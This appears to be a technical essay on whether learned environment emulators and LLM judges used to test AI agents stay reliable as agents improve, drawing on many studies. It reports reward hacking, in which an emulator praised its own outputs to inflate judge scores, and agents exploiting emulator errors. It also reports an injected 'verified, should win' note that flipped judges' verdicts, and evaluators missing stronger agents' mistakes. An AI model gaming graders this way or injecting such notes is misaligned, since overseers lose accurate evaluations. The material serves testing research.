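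| Error per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

What matters is the product $n\varepsilon$, the expected number of errors in the run. Solving for the error rate that keeps a share $s$ of runs clean gives

$$\varepsilon = 1 - s^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln s}{n}$$

so whenever the run length doubles, the error rate has to halve. To keep 90% of runs clean, the emulator can make an error on about 0.105% of steps in a 100-step run, but only 0.053% in a 200-step run.

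*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same relation to show how far small gains in accuracy extend a run. If $p$ is the accuracy per step, the longest run that has probability $s$ of containing no errors is $\ln s/\ln p$ steps. For $s$ = 50%, this is 34 steps at 98% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

### The runs are getting longer

Agents are taking on longer tasks, so an emulator that doesn't improve becomes less adequate. The usual measure of the task length agents can handle is the task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In May, the AI Security Institute estimated that the horizon at a stricter 80% success rate was doubling every 4.2 months.

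If the number of steps grows in proportion to task time, an emulator's error rate has to halve each time task time doubles, which means falling by a factor of 7 to 17 every year. That assumption could easily be wrong. An agent that writes a script can do in one call what used to take fifty, while an agent that checks its work makes extra calls. The requirement also applies only to testers who want to emulate the longest tasks that agents can do, not to those running tests of a fixed length, such as a 20-call test of a bank.

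Scaling alone seems too slow to reduce emulators' error rates as much as needed. On the corrected Chinchilla fit, a fivefold increase in training compute, about a year's growth in the largest training runs, lowers the reducible loss by about a quarter. If an emulator's error rate fell in proportion to that loss, it would also fall by about a quarter, but it would need to fall by at least 85%. The proportionality is a guess, and the calculation leaves out better algorithms and data.

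Training a model as an emulator can close the gap for a while. The trained model's 0.13% error rate on ALFWorld is nearly 180 times lower than that of the best general-purpose model in Li and colleagues' test, equivalent to two and a half years of halving every four months. But this is a one-off gain, and so far gains this large have appeared only in rule-bound environments.

### When errors are not independent

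*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors are independent "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". An emulator could do better or worse than the formula predicts.

An emulator could become less accurate over a long run because its mistakes become part of its own input. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a long-known problem for learned simulators of every kind, including video generators. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) measured it in text emulators. A standard language model passed 96.1% of state checks in the first five turns and 89.4% after turn 25. Over the same turns, the pass rate of a diffusion model, which fills in a response in any order rather than from left to right, fell from 96.8% to 91.7%.

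If each check counts as one step, about 20% of 50-step runs would have no errors at a constant accuracy of 96.8%. If accuracy dropped to 91.7% halfway through, only 5% would have no errors.

Larger models may still lose accuracy over long runs. *LEAD* (2026), which studies long reasoning puzzles, argues that larger models make fewer mistakes per step but that scaling alone does not stop the mistakes from compounding.

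A single error can also ruin a run if the emulator stays consistent with it. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) repeated the replay test in ALFWorld, using a general-purpose model with only a prompt as the emulator. The agent succeeded in 97% of emulated runs and 93% of runs in the real environment, but its actions from the emulated runs worked in only 3% of replays. In the paper's example, the agent tried an action the real environment does not support. The emulator should have returned "nothing happens", but it let the action succeed and stayed consistent with that result. Similarly, if an emulated bank accepts a transfer in a format the real bank rejects, every later balance will correctly account for a payment that could not have gone through.

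The paper's own emulator, Trace2Env, reconstructs the environment's rules and tracks what each action changes. Its success rate inside the emulation was lower (88%), but 85% of runs still succeeded in the replay. A tester who compared only the emulated success rates would have chosen the other emulator, which was almost always wrong.

However, many errors do no harm. At 71% accuracy per step, only 3% of ten-step TextWorld runs would be free of errors, yet the consistency ratio was 0.92. Most of the mismatches must have been differences in wording or details the agent never needed. An agent can also recover from some errors, for instance by asking for the balance again and getting the right figure.

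Errors may also cluster in certain runs, such as those involving an unfamiliar tool. Suppose half of all 100-step runs have no risk of error and the other half have a 2% risk at each step. The average risk per step is still 1%, but 57% of the runs have no errors, compared with 37% if every run had the same risk. *The Horizon Gap* reports a similar pattern in agents, whose long runs tend to go either fine or badly wrong, and says nobody can yet reliably predict what triggers the bad ones. If emulators behave the same way, testers won't be able to tell from average accuracy which runs to discard.

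Keeping the emulated stretch short helps in either case. *World Models* (2026), a survey, cites a bound on how far an agent's results in a learned simulator can differ from its real results. The bound is proportional to the error per step times the number of simulated steps, which is $n\varepsilon$ again. To limit this gap, the survey describes starting short simulated runs from real states, much as Li and colleagues did with real search results in WebShop.

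### A larger emulator trained for many environments

Li and colleagues trained a separate small emulator for most of their tests. Alibaba's Qwen team took the opposite approach in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, which trains one model to play seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines, phones and tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. The team used more than 10 million records of real interactions and trained in three stages:

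1. Continued pre-training on interaction records and on specialist text about subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The team left out most of the loss on turns where the tool merely repeats its input, since they teach the model little.
2. Fine-tuning on 7,094 examples in which a model reasons about what the environment will do before it writes the response.
3. Reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward from a judge model that scores each response on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency, and 10% from code that checks for definite errors.

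The team built a benchmark of 2,170 test turns. A judge model compares each emulated response with the real one and scores it out of 100 on the same five qualities.

| | 35B model | 397B model | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before emulation training | 47.7 | 54.7 | 7.0 |
| After emulation training | 56.4 | 58.7 | 2.3 |

Larger models scored higher both before and after the training, but the trained 35-billion-parameter model beat the untrained one that was eleven times larger. Newer models were not always better emulators. Qwen3.6-35B scored 42.9, almost 5 points below its predecessor of the same size, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 against 57.8 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 was better at emulating search but much worse at emulating tool calls, scoring 54.9 against 69.9. The team doesn't explain these declines.

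Even the best models were far from perfect, and the highest score on search was 37.8. GPT-5.4, which had no special training that the team knew of, scored 58.3 overall, within half a point of the large trained emulator.

The gain from training may be slightly inflated, because the reward and the benchmark use the same five qualities. During reinforcement learning, the emulator learned to praise itself in the tool's output, for example by saying the operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". To counter this, the team required exact matches where an answer was fixed and kept the code-based checks. It reports that a separate set of code-based checks supports its main results.

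The benchmark also cannot show whether errors accumulate. Each test supplies the real history and requires one response, so the emulator never continues from its own earlier mistakes.

According to the Qwen team, an agent learns little in an emulated environment unless the emulator starts with a detailed account of what the environment contains. The team trained an agent on emulated tool calls and tested it on two real benchmarks. With ordinary emulation, its score went from 32.4 to 31.5 on Tool Decathlon and from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark. When the emulator's prompts also contained instructions on how the tools should behave, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. The team concludes that the ordinary emulator had too little information on which to base its responses. But the instructions also told the emulator to inject errors and withhold partial results, so the experiment doesn't separate the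 benefit of better information from that of harder practice.

### Training agents on imperfect responses

An emulator's fidelity affects how much an agent learns from it. The Qwen team had two emulators imitate OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that was absent from the emulation training. Training with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general-purpose model, raised an agent's score from 65.4 to 66.7 on one benchmark of OpenClaw tasks but did not raise it on another. Training with the 397-billion-parameter emulator instead raised the score from 65.4 to 69.7 on the first benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on the second.

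But an agent sometimes learns more from an emulator that differs from the real system. In another experiment, the team invented fictional worlds, such as the smartphone market of 2029, and trained an agent to search for facts in them. Its score on a test with real web searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while an agent trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine reached 45.6. The emulator was instructed to keep full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent learned to open the pages. Its page visits rose from 2.5 to 4 per run, while those of the agent trained on the live engine fell to 1.5 because real summaries often contained the answer.

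*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* found something similar with an emulator that had no special training. OpenAI's o4-mini simulated the office software and judged whether each task had succeeded. An agent trained this way completed 64.7% of two-application tasks and 34.5% of three-application tasks, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for an agent trained on the real software. The paper attributes this to better error messages. Where the real calendar returned a fixed failure message, the emulated one explained that the meeting clashed with a lunch break. A safety tester could reasonably object, since the agent won't get such hints from the real calendar.

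An emulator can also help an agent while it works. Li and colleagues had agents in WebShop simulate each purchase before making it, and buy only if the emulator predicted success. With up to two checks, all seven agents improved, by 1 to 16 points. More checks did not always help. GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 33% of tasks with two checks and 26% with fifty.

The danger in training is that the agent will learn to exploit the emulator's mistakes. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) studied this with agents that do machine-learning research. Such an agent writes a program to solve a data-science problem, and its reward depends on how well the program performs. Running each program is slow, so Yang and colleagues had a language model read it and predict the score. They split the prediction for a run $\tau$ into parts:

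$$\hat r(\tau) = r(\tau) + b(\tau) + \xi(\tau)$$

Here $r$ is the true score, $b$ is the bias, which averaging more predictions does not remove, and $\xi$ is random noise. If the emulator always overrates programs that use neural networks, more training will only make the agent more likely to use them. Yang and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the bias adds a term to the bound on the agent's final shortfall, and neither more training nor smaller updates can remove that term.

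To fix this, they ran about 10% of the programs for real. They used these runs to fit a curve that maps predicted scores to true ones, which corrects the bias, and gave the real results extra weight to reduce the noise. The scores below are average percentiles on the leaderboards of past data-science competitions that the agents had not trained on.

| Source of reward | 4B agent | GPU-hours | 9B agent | GPU-hours |
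|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | – | 9.6 | – |
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
| Predictions corrected with real runs | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

Using predictions alone gave about 70% of the improvement with roughly 30% of the computing power. With the corrections, both agents did better than those trained entirely on real runs. The emulator was the same model as the untrained agent and did not change during training, so the gains did not come from learning from a stronger model. This supports Tang and colleagues' view that a model can learn from a world it generates itself, provided that the scores are checked against something real.

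The corrections mattered as much as the real runs. When Yang and colleagues mixed real and predicted scores without the corrections, the two agents reached only 13.5 and 16.8.

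## Do larger models judge more accurately?

An evaluator's output is short, often a single word, so errors don't build up and spoil it, as they can in a long emulation. But a wrong verdict directly affects the agent's score.

The most favourable evidence comes from a set of judges that differ mainly in size. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to say which of two answers was better. They trained each size both as a generative judge, which reasons in writing and then names a winner, and as a discriminative judge, which gives each answer a numerical score. In both forms, larger judges picked the better answer more often, on the paper's own benchmark and on four others.

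That benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, measures how easily irrelevant cues mislead a judge. It starts with pairs of answers for which people have already chosen the better one, then adds one of 12 kinds of cue. Some make the worse answer longer, more confident or better formatted. Another is a statement that most people prefer the worse answer. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that the cue reverses. Larger generative judges had noticeably lower rates than smaller ones, while discriminative judges had low rates at every size.

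All the judges on this ladder had learned from examples of the same kinds of cue. At 7 billion parameters, that training made a large difference to the generative judge:

| Qwen2.5-7B as a generative judge | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained as a judge | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% |
| Trained without examples of the cues | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% |
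| Trained with examples of the cues | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% |

The judge in the last row was more accurate when the misleading cue was present. For seven of the 12 cues, the cue was always attached to the worse answer, both in training and in the test. The judge may therefore have learned to penalize confident or well-formatted answers instead of ignoring those features. If so, larger judges may only have learned that shortcut better. Such a judge could fail a careful agent because the agent's report was well written.

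Accuracy also doesn't guarantee resistance to bias. Zhou and colleagues tested two existing discriminative judges built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Both were about 83% accurate without the cues, but the cues reversed 23.3% of one judge's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

### Two ways to upgrade a judge

Most testers use an existing model as a judge rather than training one, and later replace it with a bigger or newer model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares these two kinds of upgrade. To study size, it uses Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters. To study newness, it uses four successive releases from the developer MiniMax (M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). It also includes two models from other developers for reference.

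The judges evaluated answers from four datasets. LLMBar contains pairs in which the worse answer often looks better. PandaLM and Chatbot Arena contain pairs of ordinary answers and people's preferences between them. In Judge's Verdict, the judge grades one technical answer at a time on a three-level scale.

| Dataset | Examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Most accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
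| LLMBar | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | 90.0% (GLM-5.1) |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | 74.2% (mimo-v2-pro) |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | 85.7% (MiniMax-M2.7) |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | 68.0% (GLM-5.1) |

A nineteenfold increase in model size helped a great deal on LLMBar and somewhat on Chatbot Arena, but made no clear difference on Judge's Verdict or PandaLM. The drop on Judge's Verdict could be due to chance, as the dataset has only 200 examples. It also leaves little room to measure improvement, because the best judge already agreed with the human labels slightly more than people agreed with one another. PandaLM leaves more room, since the best judge's chance-corrected agreement was 0.75, compared with 0.92 for people.

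Most of the LLMBar gain came between the smallest model and the 4-billion-parameter model. The smallest did no better than guessing, which would score 50% on these pairs. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 61.7%, and a model eight times its size scored another 6 points higher.

### What the paired tests can detect

To see which steps were reliable, Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test. It ignores the examples that both judges get right or both get wrong. Let $b$ be the number of examples that only the old judge gets right, and $c$ the number that only the new judge gets right. If the two were equally good, each of these examples would be like a coin toss, so the probability of a split at least this uneven is

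$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

They ran 18 such tests, covering the three steps in each family on the three datasets of paired answers. With that many tests, about one would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. After the correction, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters passed, on LLMBar and on Chatbot Arena. None of the nine steps between MiniMax releases passed even the uncorrected threshold, and none changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points.

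That is weaker evidence against upgrading than it sounds. Suppose two successive releases differ in this way on 42 of the LLMBar pairs (10%). The newer one would have to win 28 of them, a gain of over 3 points, to pass the uncorrected threshold, and would have to gain about 5 points to pass the corrected one. The test could therefore miss a run of small improvements on LLMBar, although it should be more sensitive on Chatbot Arena, which has almost five times as many pairs. It also compares only neighbouring models, not those further apart. The 6-point rise on LLMBar between 4 and 32 billion parameters took two steps, and it may well be real even though neither step was significant after correction.

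The choice of model family mattered more than size among the Qwen3 models. On LLMBar, GLM-5.1 was 22 points more accurate than Qwen3-32B, a slightly larger gap than that between the largest and smallest Qwen3 models. A tester who picked the largest model in a familiar family could easily end up with a mediocre judge.

### Less bias, but not none

Yang and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers in each LLMBar pair. Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, while the MiniMax releases changed theirs on 12% to 15%. When they padded an answer with harmless filler, their measure of verbosity bias was 0.55 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax. Both comparisons are between different model families, so they don't isolate the effect of size. Sensitivity to answer order did not fall steadily with newer MiniMax releases, since the latest, M2.7, changed its verdict on 15% of pairs.

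Of the eight Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, those that were more accurate on LLMBar tended to reverse their verdicts less often when the two answers swapped places (correlation −0.96). Part of this correlation is built in, because a judge that reverses its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. Even the judges with the lowest reversal rates reversed more than one verdict in ten.

The study covers two main model families and a small number of prompts, and it uses chat answers rather than agents' trajectories. The MiniMax releases also differ in ways that nobody outside the company controlled, so Yang and colleagues claim only that the two upgrade paths behaved differently under the same conditions.

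### The same question in different words

A tester may also reword the judge's instructions, and a good judge should still return the same verdicts. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 25 judges and 880 items. In one task, one version of the instruction asked whether a statement was "factually correct" and another asked whether it was "accurate". The other tasks were to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, to pick the more relevant of two passages and to pick the better of two responses.

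Some judges change their answers even when the prompt stays the same. To separate that noise from the effect of wording, the experimenters also repeated the original prompt. They then took the difference:

$$\Delta = (\text{agreement after rewording}) - (\text{agreement on repeating the same prompt})$$

A value of −0.05 means rewording lowers agreement by 5 percentage points more than the judge's own noise does. Bellibatlu and colleagues applied this measure to Qwen3 models of three sizes. The dashes mark cases where the judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time, which they considered too noisy to interpret.

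| Task | Agreement after rewording: 8B | 14B | 32B | Net cost of rewording: 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 85.2% | 88.8% | 95.2% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Coherence | 56.0% | 57.6% | 70.4% | – | – | 27.2 |
| Relevance | 87.0% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Preference | 76.9% | 86.9% | 95.4% | – | 5.0 | 2.7 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude from the right-hand columns that parameter count did not predict stability. In the left-hand columns, agreement after rewording rose with size on every task. Both findings hold because larger models improved mainly by varying less when given the same prompt again. On coherence, the 8-billion-parameter model repeated its rating for an identical prompt 73% of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 98% of the time. Most of the larger model's remaining inconsistency came from changes in wording.

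A tester who runs each judgement once would benefit from the larger model, since all that matters then is whether the verdict changes. But a tester can also ask the same question several times, which reduces noise but doesn't remove an effect of the wording.

The format of the question mattered more than the size of the judge. Averaged over the judges steady enough to interpret, rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 points on the five-point coherence scale. Merging the ratings into "high" and "low" reduced that drop to 7.4 points. A safety tester should therefore get steadier answers by asking "was this run unsafe?" than by asking for a danger rating from 1 to 5.

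### Size compared with reasoning

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested decision models, a recent type of judge that answers a fixed question with a probability and writes no text. Three of the families tested had models of more than one size. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can spot the correct answer to a hard problem, LLMBar is the adversarial set that Yang and colleagues used, and RewardBench 2 tests whether a judge can pick the best of four answers. Random guessing would average about 42%. In the checklist version, the judge answers several yes-or-no questions about each response separately, such as whether its final answer is correct.

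| Family | Size | Picking the best answer | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kev | 0.8B | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| Kev | 4B | 65.2% | 73.5% |
| Kev | 9B | 67.3% | 74.4% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 9B | 66.2% | 71.1% |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 27B | 71.2% | 80.1% |
| pplx (Perplexity) | 4.5B | 69.8% | 78.2% |
| pplx (Perplexity) | 27B | 81.5% | 84.1% |

The smallest Kev model scored close to chance, much like Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar. Going from 4 to 9 billion parameters added between 0 and 3 points, depending on the benchmark and the type of question. This small gain doesn't necessarily indicate a plateau, because the step is only slightly more than a doubling. When judges simply picked the best answer, each doubling in size added about 2 points for Kev, 3 for Clef and 4 or 5 for pplx. The last three doublings in Yang and colleagues' LLMBar comparison of model sizes added about 2 points each. So judges seem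 to improve quickly with size until they can do the task at all, then slowly. The Clef and pplx figures are rougher evidence than the Kev ones, because the developers of those two model families may have changed more than the size.

Letting a small model reason made a much larger difference. Subramanian used Qwen3.5-4B as an ordinary generative judge, first telling it to output only a verdict and then allowing it up to 4,000 tokens of reasoning.

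| Judge | JudgeBench | LLMBar | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, verdict only | 65.6% | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, with reasoning | 84.0% | 84.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.6, verdict only | 84.4% | 87.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | 89.6% | 87.8% |

With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model roughly matched GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Reasoning added 13 to 18 points, a gain that would take several doublings in size at the rates above. Subramanian ran the reasoning version with the answers in only one order, but the gain is far too large for that to explain. Reasoning was also slow, with a median of almost two minutes per verdict on a laptop.

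Reasoning seems to help judges more than it helped the emulators in EnvSimBench, where it rarely changed the state scores by more than 3 points. This makes future evaluators more promising than the comparisons across model sizes suggest, though the gains would come from reasoning rather than size.

A reference answer can also make up for an evaluator's small size. When Subramanian gave Kev-4B a short solution to each JudgeBench problem, written by GPT-5.6, its accuracy rose from 66.6% to 88.0%. The two pplx models, 11 points apart without the solutions, scored 91.4% and 93.1% with them. In the landlord test, the equivalent is to tell the evaluator which Hale is the landlord, so that it only has to compare two names, which even a small model can do. But this depends on the task having one right answer. On a part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, Kev-4B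 scored 28% with a reference and 50% with a checklist.

### Why the answer depends on what is judged

Larger Qwen3 models judged more accurately than smaller ones on LLMBar, but hardly more accurately on PandaLM. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible explanation. It looked for scaling laws in judging by training Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. In each pair, the answer with more net votes counted as the better one.

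The model gives each answer a score $r$, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that the first is better:

$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here the loss depends on the probability that the model gives to the better answer, so a lower loss means closer agreement with whoever labelled the pair. Wang and colleagues measured it on 12 test sets and found three patterns:

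- On adversarial tests, where the worse answer contains a planted error or is fluent but off the point, the loss fell as a power law as training data grew, for every size of model. Bigger models also did better.
- On objective tests, such as mathematics, code and exam questions, larger models improved in the same way on more of the tests, while smaller ones improved little or not at all.
- On subjective tests, where the labels are the preferences of particular people or of another AI model, there was no trend.

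The judges may have kept improving even though their subjective results were flat. Wang and colleagues found that their models became more neutral about style as training went on, while some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer answers. A judge that stops rewarding length will disagree more with labels that favour longer answers. Disagreement among the people who supplied the labels also limits how low the loss can go.

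These patterns fit the other studies fairly well. Among the Qwen3 models, accuracy rose most with size on LLMBar, one of the adversarial tests, and stayed flat on PandaLM, which records people's preferences. Chatbot Arena fits less well, since its labels are also people's preferences but the larger Qwen3 models did somewhat better on it. Wang and colleagues' models are discriminative judges trained on millions of votes, so a prompted off-the-shelf model might not follow the same curves.

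### Which kind is a safety verdict?

The verdict in the landlord test combines all three kinds of judgement. Whether the agent asked which Hale was the landlord before it paid is an objective question, and the evaluator can find the answer in the trajectory. This takes careful reading more than knowledge, so even a fairly small model may manage it.

An agent's closing message might be polite and confident but wrong, such as "I've paid this month's rent to your landlord, Mr Hale." Detecting the error is similar to the task in the adversarial tests, so there is some reason to expect larger evaluators to do better.

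It is more subjective whether the agent took a risk the user had not accepted, and graders may well disagree about it. The *WorldPM* results give no reason to expect larger models to judge questions like this more accurately.

Testers can reduce this problem by replacing criteria that depend on taste, such as "Was the agent careless?", with factual ones, such as "Did the agent pay a recipient that the user had not confirmed?" Subramanian's checklists work similarly and mostly helped the weaker judges. They raised Kev-4B's accuracy on LLMBar from 71.8% to 81.1%, but the five strongest decision models gained almost nothing.

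There is also evidence that larger judges don't always resist manipulation better. In some pairs of answers, Subramanian added a note to the worse one telling the evaluator that it had been verified and should win. All the judges had instructions to ignore such claims. When the Kev models picked the better of two answers, the note reversed 23% of correct verdicts at 0.8 billion parameters, 32% at 4 billion and 36% at 9 billion. With checklists, the share fell from 42% to 24% and then 16%. The smallest model's figures mean little because it was nearly guessing, so few of its correct verdicts reflected real ability. But between 4 and 9 billion parameters, extra size gave no protection when the judge compared two answers directly.

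The same note affected other judges very differently. It reversed none of the correct verdicts of DReX-Max, a 27-billion-parameter decision model, 18% of those of Clef, which is the same size, and 77% of those of the generative Qwen3.5-4B without reasoning. An agent's trajectory is largely text that the agent wrote, so a tester has good reason to measure this weakness directly rather than infer it from a judge's size or accuracy.

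### Judging agents' trajectories

Subramanian also tested judges on 292 web-agent runs from AgentRewardBench, a benchmark with expert labels. This task is much closer to the evaluator's real job. Each judge received the goal, the agent's actions and shortened reasoning, and the text of the final page. It then judged whether the agent had succeeded, caused unintended side effects or repeated itself needlessly.

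The most useful measure of how well a judge recognizes success is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gets 1.

| Judge | Size | Telling success from failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kev | 4B | 0.887 |
| pplx | 4.5B | 0.870 |
| pplx | 27B | 0.921 |
| Clef | 9B | 0.870 |
| Clef | 27B | 0.906 |
| GPT-5.6, verdict only | unpublished | 0.907 |
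| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | unpublished | 0.918 |

In both families with two sizes to compare, the larger model scored higher. This is probably the most relevant evidence for larger evaluators, though it comes from only two pairs of models, and the differences were a few hundredths. Size again predicted scores poorly across families, since Kev-4B did at least as well as a Clef model more than twice its size. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6's score by only 0.011, much less than on JudgeBench, perhaps because reading what an agent did requires less reasoning than checking a mathematical answer.

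A judge that does better on this measure can still make more errors of one kind, because its verdicts also depend on how much evidence of success is needed for it to pass a run. The benchmark's runs comprise about 92 successes and 200 failures. At the default threshold of 50%, the published rates imply that Kev-4B correctly failed 157 of the failures and wrongly failed 11 of the successes, while the 27-billion-parameter pplx model correctly failed 181 and wrongly failed 27. Switching from Kev-4B to the pplx model would lower an unchanged agent's apparent success rate from 42% to 29%.

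Long trajectories may be harder for small judges. On a separate benchmark of long documents, Kev-4B scored 78% at about 4,000 tokens and about 20 points lower at twice that length, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length. But training matters as well as size. The 4.5-billion-parameter pplx model scored 70% on the documents it could process, about the same as the 27-billion-parameter pplx model scored on the whole set.

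Of the three labels, unintended side effects, such as a payment to the wrong Hale, are the closest to what a safety tester looks for. Every judge did badly on this label. Subramanian reports F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases caught. A judge that caught 30% of the cases, and was right in 30% of its flags, would have an F1 of 30%. The generative judges, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning, scored between 27% and 34% on side effects and between 84% and 90% on needless repetition.

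The decision models scored between 6.5% and 35.3% on side effects, except Kev-4B, which flagged none at the default threshold because it never gave a side effect a probability above 42.5%. Only 19 of the runs contained a side effect, too few to tell whether larger judges are better at detecting them. Catching one more would raise a judge's true-positive rate by about 5 points.

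## Can an evaluator keep up with the agents it judges?

Larger evaluators are usually somewhat more accurate than smaller ones when both judge the same runs. But testers mostly want to judge new agents, which fail less often than old ones and make mistakes that are harder to spot.

### When failures become rare

Suppose an evaluator flags 85% of unsafe runs (its true-positive rate, $t$) and 10% of sound runs (its false-positive rate, $f$). If a share $\pi$ of the agent's runs are unsafe, the share of flagged runs that are real failures is

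$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

For 10,000 runs, this gives:

| Agent's true failure rate | Real failures flagged | Sound runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 2,040 of 2,400 | 760 of 7,600 | 73% |
| 5% | 425 of 500 | 950 of 9,500 | 31% |
| 1% | 85 of 100 | 990 of 9,900 | 8% |

The evaluator is equally accurate in all three rows. Its flags become less trustworthy only because the agent has improved.

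The evaluator also hides most of that improvement. Between the first row and the last, the agent's failure rate falls by a factor of 24, but the share of runs flagged falls only from 28% to 10.75%. If the agent then halved its failure rate again, the evaluator would flag 10.4% of runs, which is hard to tell apart from 10.75%.

An evaluator for very safe agents mainly needs to raise fewer false alarms, since catching more failures would barely help. At a failure rate of 1%, only 9% of its flags would be correct even if it caught every unsafe run. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise that share to 46%, and getting back to 73% would take a false-positive rate of about 0.3%.

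How much this matters depends on how the flags are used. They are useful to a safety tester, who can find 85 of the 100 failures by reading the 1,075 flagged runs in the last row, about a ninth of the records. In training, nobody reads the flagged runs. The agent loses reward on every one, and 92% of those penalties would be for runs in which it did nothing wrong.

### Better agents make less obvious mistakes

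The calculation assumes that the evaluator keeps catching 85% of failures as agents improve. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in *Variation in Verification*, using exam-style questions. They had 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each answer questions and check answers. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 reasoning questions.

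Each model attempted each question 64 times. A model's strength was the share of its attempts that were correct, and a question's difficulty was the average share of correct attempts across all 15 models. Every model then checked up to eight answers per question from every model, half of them wrong where possible. The checker had no reference solution and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect.

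On harder questions, evaluators rejected a larger share of correct answers (false alarms), while their ability to catch wrong ones showed no clear trend. Evaluators tended to work out their own solution and compare it with the answer they were judging. On hard problems, their own solution was often wrong, and 39.1% of the false alarms on those problems involved such a mistake.

The strength of the model that wrote the answer mostly affected how many wrong answers the evaluator caught. Qwen2.5-72B flagged 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. This share is the paper's true-negative rate, with correct answers as the positive case. The two Qwen models come from the same developer, so shared blind spots may explain part of the drop, but nearly all the evaluators showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

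Zhou and colleagues suggest that weak models make errors that are easy to spot, such as contradicting themselves or getting simple sums wrong. A strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. When they had a separate model look for easily spotted errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger models.

These figures make the rarity problem worse. Suppose that as an agent's failure rate falls to 1%, the evaluator's true-positive rate also falls, from 68% to 17%. With a false-positive rate of 10%, only 1.7% of its flags would be real, barely above the 1% expected from choosing runs at random. This may be too pessimistic, because evaluators also accepted more of the correct answers when a stronger model wrote them, so the false-positive rate may fall too. At 2%, about 8% of the flags would be real again. But the evaluator would still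 miss 83 of every 100 failures, and reviewing the flagged runs would not reveal them.

### Does a stronger evaluator close the gap?

The benefit of upgrading the evaluator along with the agent depended on how hard the questions were. Averaged over all questions, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking answers. On questions that the models got right 40 to 50% of the time, checking improved steadily as evaluators got stronger. On hard questions, which the models got right 10 to 30% of the time, checking barely improved. Accuracy levelled off at about 65% in mathematics, where guessing would give 50%, and stayed flat in the other two subjects.

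Zhou and colleagues also compared a strong evaluator, GPT-4o, with a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how much the share of correct answers rose when they kept only the answers that the evaluator accepted. The stronger a model's answers were, the less the choice of evaluator mattered. With strong models, both evaluators raised the share by at most about 10 percentage points. GPT-4o lost most of its advantage there because it too missed the strong models' mistakes.

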